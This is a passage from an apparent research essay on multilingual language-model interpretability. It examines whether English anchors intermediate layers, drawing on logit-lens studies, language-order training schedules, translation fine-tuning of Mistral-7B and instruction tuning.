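The results are measurements of prediction error, so they don't show which language anchors these models. The models trained on equal amounts of English and Russian would be especially useful for finding out. When such a model processes Mongolian, which isn't closely related to either language, the logit lens might return English, Russian or both. If it consistently returned more English than Russian, English's share of the training data couldn't be the cause. The lens could be, because raw decoding tends to show more English than other probes do, so the result would need checking with a second method.

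### The order in which a model learns languages

A model that learns English first could build its concepts from English and attach later languages to them. English would then remain the anchor even if the other languages caught up in quantity of training data. Schäfer and colleagues' experiments with copies of English suggest that early training can leave a lasting structure, but they didn't measure whether one language anchored the intermediate layers.

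Foroutan and colleagues compared four schedules on models with 3 billion parameters:

- all languages from the start
- English alone for the first quarter, then all languages
- English alone for the first quarter, then English with Arabic, Chinese and Russian for the second quarter, then all languages
- these four languages for the first quarter, then all languages

Adding new languages temporarily made the model worse at the earlier ones, but the schedule made little difference to the final error on most languages. The model did best on English under the third schedule, which also contained the most English.

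These schedules change English's total share along with the order. Suppose the full mixture is 40% English. A model that starts with a quarter of English-only training then ends up with

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 55%

Suppose a model's training data is 40% English overall, and the first quarter of training is entirely English. English would then make up (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20% of the remaining three quarters. A second model could be trained on the same two stages in reverse, so that any difference in the anchor language would come from the order. The later stage might have more influence simply because it is more recent, so both models should end with the same short stretch of mixed training.

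The order in which a model learns languages is unlikely to explain an English anchor in models that train on all their languages from the start, as Apertus does. English features might still form earlier in such a model because every batch contains more English, but that would be an effect of English's share of the tokens.

### Translation training and instruction tuning

Zhang and colleagues increased latent English in Mistral-7B with very little training. They trained it to translate 10,000 Swahili and 10,000 Hindi product reviews into English. The data didn't include the labels "positive" or "negative", but the model's accuracy at giving these labels in the review's language rose from 76.9% to 84.6%, averaged over 20 languages. For Chinese, Japanese and Russian reviews, which weren't in the training data, the logit lens showed a higher probability for the English label in the intermediate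 layers after training.

English's share of all training tokens can't explain this. At 200 tokens per pair, the 20,000 pairs contain 4 million tokens, or 0.0002% of a training run as long as Llama-2's. English's share of the most recent training might explain it, because the model was trained to predict only the English side of each pair.

Another possible explanation is that the training only shifted probability to the labels from words that weren't labels. The English label would then become more probable in the middle layers and the Chinese label more probable at the end, even if the model's preference for English over Chinese didn't change.

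Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with Chinese as the target language. Accuracy improved about as much, averaging 90.6% after training on Swahili and Hindi, compared with 90.2% when the target was English. (These figures are higher than those above because the model didn't have to answer in the language of the review.) They don't report logit lens results for this version, which would be the most informative comparison. More Chinese in the middle layers would mean that the language a model learns to produce helps determine its latent language, while more English again would mean that the training had only made an existing English pathway more visible.

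Instruction tuning has much less effect. Bayazit and colleagues found modest differences between original and tuned models, with little consistent shift towards English. These differences were much smaller than the changes between checkpoints during pretraining. The original models already had a similar English bias, so the bias probably doesn't come from instruction tuning.

Both findings can be true, because the two studies involved different kinds of training. Every example in the Mistral experiment asked for a translation into English. Instruction data covers many tasks, and an English request with an English answer gives a model no practice at turning another language into English.

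The two studies also measured different hidden states. Zhang and colleagues applied the lens where the model was about to choose between two known labels, on reviews like those in the training data. Bayazit and colleagues used general exam questions, started reading hidden states in the middle of the text, and identified the language of whatever the intermediate layers produced. Training could make English more prominent when the model chooses a label and change little elsewhere. Running both measurements on Mistral-7B before and after the translation training would show whether this happened.
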